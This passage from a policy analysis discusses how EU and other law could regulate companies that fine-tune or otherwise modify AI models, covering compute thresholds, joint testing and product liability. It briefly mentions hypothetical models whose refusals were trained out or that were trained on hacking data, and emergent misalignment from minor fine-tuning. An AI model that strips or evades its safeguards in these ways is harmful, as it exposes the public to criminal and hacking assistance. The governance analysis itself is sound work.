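Williams and colleagues recommend that policymakers issue guidance now and, whenever a law regulates original developers, require them to account for likely modifications. Under their proposal, policymakers would then watch for harm and regulate modifiers if these measures prove insufficient. SB 1047 took a similar approach, leaving the original developer responsible for small modifications.

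The weak point is that policymakers are supposed to wait for evidence of harm. Confirmed cases are scarce, perhaps because causation is hard to prove, and the same difficulty could hide that evidence.

### Choosing which modifiers to regulate

If a law regulates modifiers, Williams and colleagues want it to cover only some of them. A criterion for choosing them should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. The table gives their view of the main candidate criteria.

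| Criterion | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier's size | Easy to measure; finds firms with resources | Poor guide to risk |
| Control of the weights | Finds those better able to reduce the risk | Leaves out API customers; may seem unfair to open models |
| Compute used | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap changes; a modifier can stop just below the line |
| Amount of training data | Perhaps a better guide than the kind of modification | Misses small, harmful datasets and methods other than fine-tuning |
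| Kind of training data, such as data on chemical weapons | Finds fine-tuning more likely to raise some risks | Hard to separate from ordinary science |
| Kind of modification, such as altering safeguards | Fairly good guide to some risks | Ignores the size of the change; new methods make it out of date |
| Gain in capability | Probably a good guide to some risks | Needs tests, and only after the modification |
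| Original model's compute | May be a good guide to the base model's risk | Leaves out the modification itself |

None of these meets all four standards. A rule based on the kind of modification is also easy to avoid. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a company could steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it and argue that it had made no substantial modification, even if the effect was the same.

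The kind of training data looks more useful than the table suggests, because a modifier knows it before training and doesn't have to test anything. The security firm that made Birch, the derivative with the improved hacking score, knew it was training on hacking exercises. But firms that train models to defend networks use much the same data.

### When a modifier would have duties

Williams and colleagues combine several criteria in a sequence of questions:

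1. Is the original model already regulated? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier knowingly change the model's safeguards in a significant way? If so, it has duties.
3. If not, does it have other reasons to believe that the modification could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, it has duties too.

Reasons of the last kind include a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks in high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. For compute, the paper suggests starting with a threshold of 10% of the one at which the law begins to cover original models. If the law used the EU's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for modifiers would be 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of what the European Commission allows modifiers of systemic-risk models who don't know the original compute, but still about 40,000 times what the s1 team used.

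A modifier with duties would have to register, describe the change and say what it plans to do with the model. It would then have to show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that it had dealt with the risk, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment.

Duties could be divided as they are in aviation, where a company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft must test and document how they affect the whole plane, but doesn't have to certify the plane from scratch. A modifier could similarly show that the original developer's safety case still holds.

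This works well for the two invented derivatives of Alder if the law covers Alder. Cedar's maker, who trained out the refusals, has duties under the second question, and Birch's maker has duties under the third. The paper also suggests an exemption if the original developer has shown that its model is not dangerous even without safeguards. A worst-case test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss could therefore exempt everyone who later removes the refusals.

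It works less well for people who cause harm by accident. Suppose a company fine-tunes Alder on recipes and doesn't notice that Alder now refuses half as many criminal requests, because it never checked. The company did not act knowingly and may have no other reason to suspect a problem. A modifier who runs no tests is therefore less likely to have duties than one who does. The law could close this gap by judging modifiers on what a careful modifier would have known, since researchers have published findings that harmless training can weaken refusals.

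The first question causes another problem when a modified model exceeds a compute threshold that its base model did not. Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but Composer 2 itself probably exceeds that threshold. If the law covered only modifications of base models above the threshold, Cursor would have no duties as a modifier. The law would need to treat a model like Composer 2 as a new model.

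### Compute or consequences

In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), Hacker and Holweg propose extending the AI Act's rule on substantial modification, which covers only high-risk systems, to general-purpose models by analogy. Otherwise, they argue, a firm could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result.

Under this test, a modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification exceeds the one-third compute threshold or if consequence scanning reveals a major new risk. In consequence scanning, the modifier works through how a change could affect everyone involved. It is related to failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product can fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how easy they are to detect.

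(They were responding to the EU AI Office's draft, but they describe its line as the relative one that the final guidelines adopted, so the argument carries over.)

The scan can also cover changes that leave the weights alone. A chatbot that looks up documents in an ordinary company archive would raise no concern, but one that draws on a nuclear regulator's files might. This addresses a complaint in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI for hacking, that the one-third rule never applies to someone who builds a harness around a model, because they use no training compute. Williams and colleagues would also cover harness-builders.

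Hacker and Holweg would treat removing refusals by changing the weights as a substantial modification, however little compute it takes, so Cedar's maker would be a provider. Birch's maker would probably be one too, because the hacking exercises would stand out in a scan.

The scan is weaker when the training data look harmless. Hacker and Holweg reject a rule based on dataset size because even minimal fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", a broad and unexpected change in behaviour. Someone who only thinks through the consequences of fine-tuning is unlikely to foresee such a change. Finding one takes a test, but their proposal uses the scan to decide who must test.

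The duties a modifier would take on as a provider also do not match the risks that would make it one. In one of their examples, a firm fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model starts falsely accusing a real person of crimes. They would make the firm an ordinary provider, but an ordinary provider's duties on documentation and copyright would not stop the accusations.

Hacker and Holweg propose adding a middle level of duty to the AI Act. Anyone who made a substantial modification would have to evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change, while those making minor modifications would only have to think through the consequences and keep records. They would like the Commission to settle this in a delegated act, or in detailed guidance if that isn't possible.

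### Joint testing and a library of base models

Hacker and Holweg call their wider scheme "federated compliance". The original developer tests the base model on standard benchmarks and publishes the results. The modifier runs the same tests on its own version, compares the results, and adds tests for its intended use. A hospital supplier, for instance, would test the model's medical advice, which the original developer may never have examined closely.

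Neither they nor Williams and colleagues say who pays for the tests. Presumably each party pays for those assigned to it. This would cost modifiers less than it might seem, because one set of published results for a popular base model could serve thousands of derivatives. But a modifier's own tests can still cost more than the training it did.

The comparison needs an unaltered copy of the base model. Open weights are easy to keep, but a company can withdraw a closed model at any time. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary library in which developers deposit reference versions of their models. The files would take up a manageable gigabytes to terabytes of storage. A separate voluntary register would record the main features of modified models.

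Developers would have a strong incentive to use the library, because if a developer deposited no reference version, a court could presume that the base model was at fault unless the developer proved otherwise. This presumption would need new legislation. Hacker and Holweg argue that depositing would not be compulsory in practice, because a developer could instead produce good documentation or show its evidence to a neutral third party in confidence.

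The third party seems the better choice for closed models, because a store holding many companies' secret weights would be an obvious target for thieves. Developers of open models lose nothing by depositing files that anyone can download.

The register of modifications is less promising, since the people a regulator most wants to find are the least likely to sign up. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also proposes registration, to record who holds each layer of an AI system, from the computers it runs on to the logs of its conduct. Sensibly, recording a company as the owner of a system would not make it responsible for layers it can't control.

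### Product liability for modified models

The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI, and member states have until December 2026 to write the new version into national law. It covers death and injury, damage to consumers' property, and the loss or corruption of their data. Discrimination and defamation fall under other laws. The directive probably would not cover money stolen with Cedar's help either.

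According to Hacker and Holweg, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market becomes a manufacturer too. The new manufacturer is liable only for defects in the part it changed. The modification also restarts the period after which claims expire.

Joint testing would help a court to divide the blame. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to advise patients on their medicines, and the model recommends a harmful dose. Testers put the same 1,000 questions to the base model and the modified one:

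| Harmful answers, base model | Harmful answers, modified model | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | the modifier |
| 30 | 30 | the original developer |
| 10 | 30 | probably both |

If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, which helps when one of them is bankrupt or abroad.

Rare failures are harder to trace. To be 95% sure that a base model gives a particular harmful answer less than once in 10,000 tries, testers need to run about 30,000 tries without seeing that answer.

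The comparison also understates the original developer's responsibility in a case like Cedar's. Cedar answers criminal requests that Alder refuses, so the harmful answers appear to come from the modification, but the knowledge in them came from Alder. Hacker and Holweg cite rulings from Ohio and Germany under which a manufacturer may have to guard against foreseeable misuse. By that standard, the company behind Alder should share the liability, since it could foresee that someone would remove the refusals. A court would also need to test Alder with its refusals removed.

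Hacker and Holweg want anyone who becomes a provider under the AI Act, and nobody else, to become a manufacturer under the directive. A single definition of substantial modification would be simpler. But if courts also accepted the Commission's view that few modifiers below the one-third threshold are providers, almost no modifier would be a manufacturer. A patient harmed by a lightly fine-tuned model might then have no claim under the directive, because the original developer could blame the modification and the modifier would not count as a manufacturer.

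The general product safety rules instead define a change as substantial if the original risk assessment did not foresee it, it increases the danger, and the end user did not make it. This definition fits models better because it doesn't depend on compute or on a conformity assessment. Hacker and Holweg prefer the AI Act's definition because the Act deals specifically with AI.

National tort law covers the remaining harms and applies to modifiers whether or not they are providers. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the AI Act as a guide to what reasonable care requires. They also draw on a 2013 German ruling that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it failed to act after learning of them. A modifier who ignores complaints about a model could likewise be liable. But the victim usually has to prove fault, and the Commission has withdrawn the proposed AI Liability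 Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove.

### What each side has to tell the other

Both schemes depend on information that companies don't always share. The AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models a general description of the model and how it was developed, according to the law firm Freshfields. Williams and colleagues would add a list of forbidden or risky modifications, recommended tests and clear version numbers. In return, modifiers would report any incidents.

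*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks developers to say whether their model is suitable for high-risk systems, and under what conditions. Such a statement would have helped the bank in the earlier example, which fine-tuned a chat model to score loan applicants. The paper also notes that the AI Act provides for the AI Office to recommend voluntary contract terms, and that model clauses for public buyers already exist.

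*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by compliance professionals, includes the case of an IT company that sells a chatbot platform built on GPT-4. The company had trouble making sure that OpenAI delivered the documentation it needed. Because it had changed only the prompts and the documents the model could consult, it concluded that it wasn't the provider of a general-purpose model, but it decided to keep technical records anyway.

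Hacker and Holweg might see that company's status differently. They think a firm becomes a model's provider if it puts its own name on the model in a way that suggests it helped develop it. A firm would avoid this by using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT", so the rule is easy to follow but not very useful to the public.

Modifiers with less control depend more on the developer. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites a 2026 proposal that providers should have to disclose more to modifiers who have less control. A customer who fine-tunes through an API would then be entitled to more information than someone who holds the weights.

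Williams and colleagues also suggest borrowing from EU food law, under which a business must know who supplied each ingredient and whom it sold its product to. Modifiers could easily record which model they started from and what they changed. But those who publish weights for anonymous download cannot know who has them.

### Original developers who are abroad, defunct or unaware

Neither paper treats these cases at length, but the two schemes would cope with them differently.

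*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that models move between countries very easily. This weakens any scheme that relies on the original developer, such as the one Williams and colleagues recommend, because European authorities may struggle to enforce a duty against a company in China. If the weights are open, a European modifier can still run the joint tests without the company's help. Hacker and Holweg would also extend some online platform duties to services that host models, which would give authorities a nearby party to approach. Williams and colleagues leave the regulation of hosts for further work.

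If the developer has gone out of business, its safety case may survive, but nobody will update it. The proposed library would be most useful in this case, since it would keep a copy of the base model for comparison. However, it would not provide a source of compensation. Under the directive, a patient harmed by a defect that came entirely from the base model could not recover damages from the modifier.

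A developer may also never learn that a derivative exists, but it can still meet a duty to consider likely modifications before release, because that doesn't require knowing who the modifiers are. Under Hacker and Holweg's scheme, a developer who didn't know about a modification is generally not liable for a fault that appears only in the modified model, as long as the developer no longer controlled the model and gave adequate instructions.

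### Objections from open-source developers and small firms

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *Regulating AI Hypothetically and in Reality* that open-source developers don't control all of their inputs or all later uses of their work, and that holding them to account for either is futile. Williams and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that the law should require only measures that suit the way a developer releases its model. That is a fair answer for duties such as monitoring customers, but it doesn't excuse a developer from testing a model before publishing the weights, the only point at which it has full control.

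Contracts are a poor way to divide these duties. Orrick suggests that a developer could limit what a licensee may fine-tune, but warns that an open model could lose its exemption under the AI Act if the developer adds contract terms. The Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions, so a ban on removing a model's refusals might be acceptable, although a general limit on fine-tuning would not be.

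Small firms object to the cost. In *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons also points to a timing problem. Because older models have until August 2027 to comply, a company that made a small change to one could have duties before the original developer did. The firm calls this "farcical" and thinks the delay should extend to all modified versions. It is right about trivial changes, but a delay for every version would also cover derivatives like Birch and Cedar.

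Williams and colleagues respond to the cost objection by covering few modifiers and starting with a high compute threshold. Hacker and Holweg would let small firms that adapt existing models meet their duties by thinking through the consequences, following an established code of conduct and filling in standard forms. Those firms would still be as liable as anyone else for harm they caused. The revised directive makes it easier in some cases for victims to show that an AI product was defective, so a small firm that skipped the optional tests might have little evidence to defend itself.
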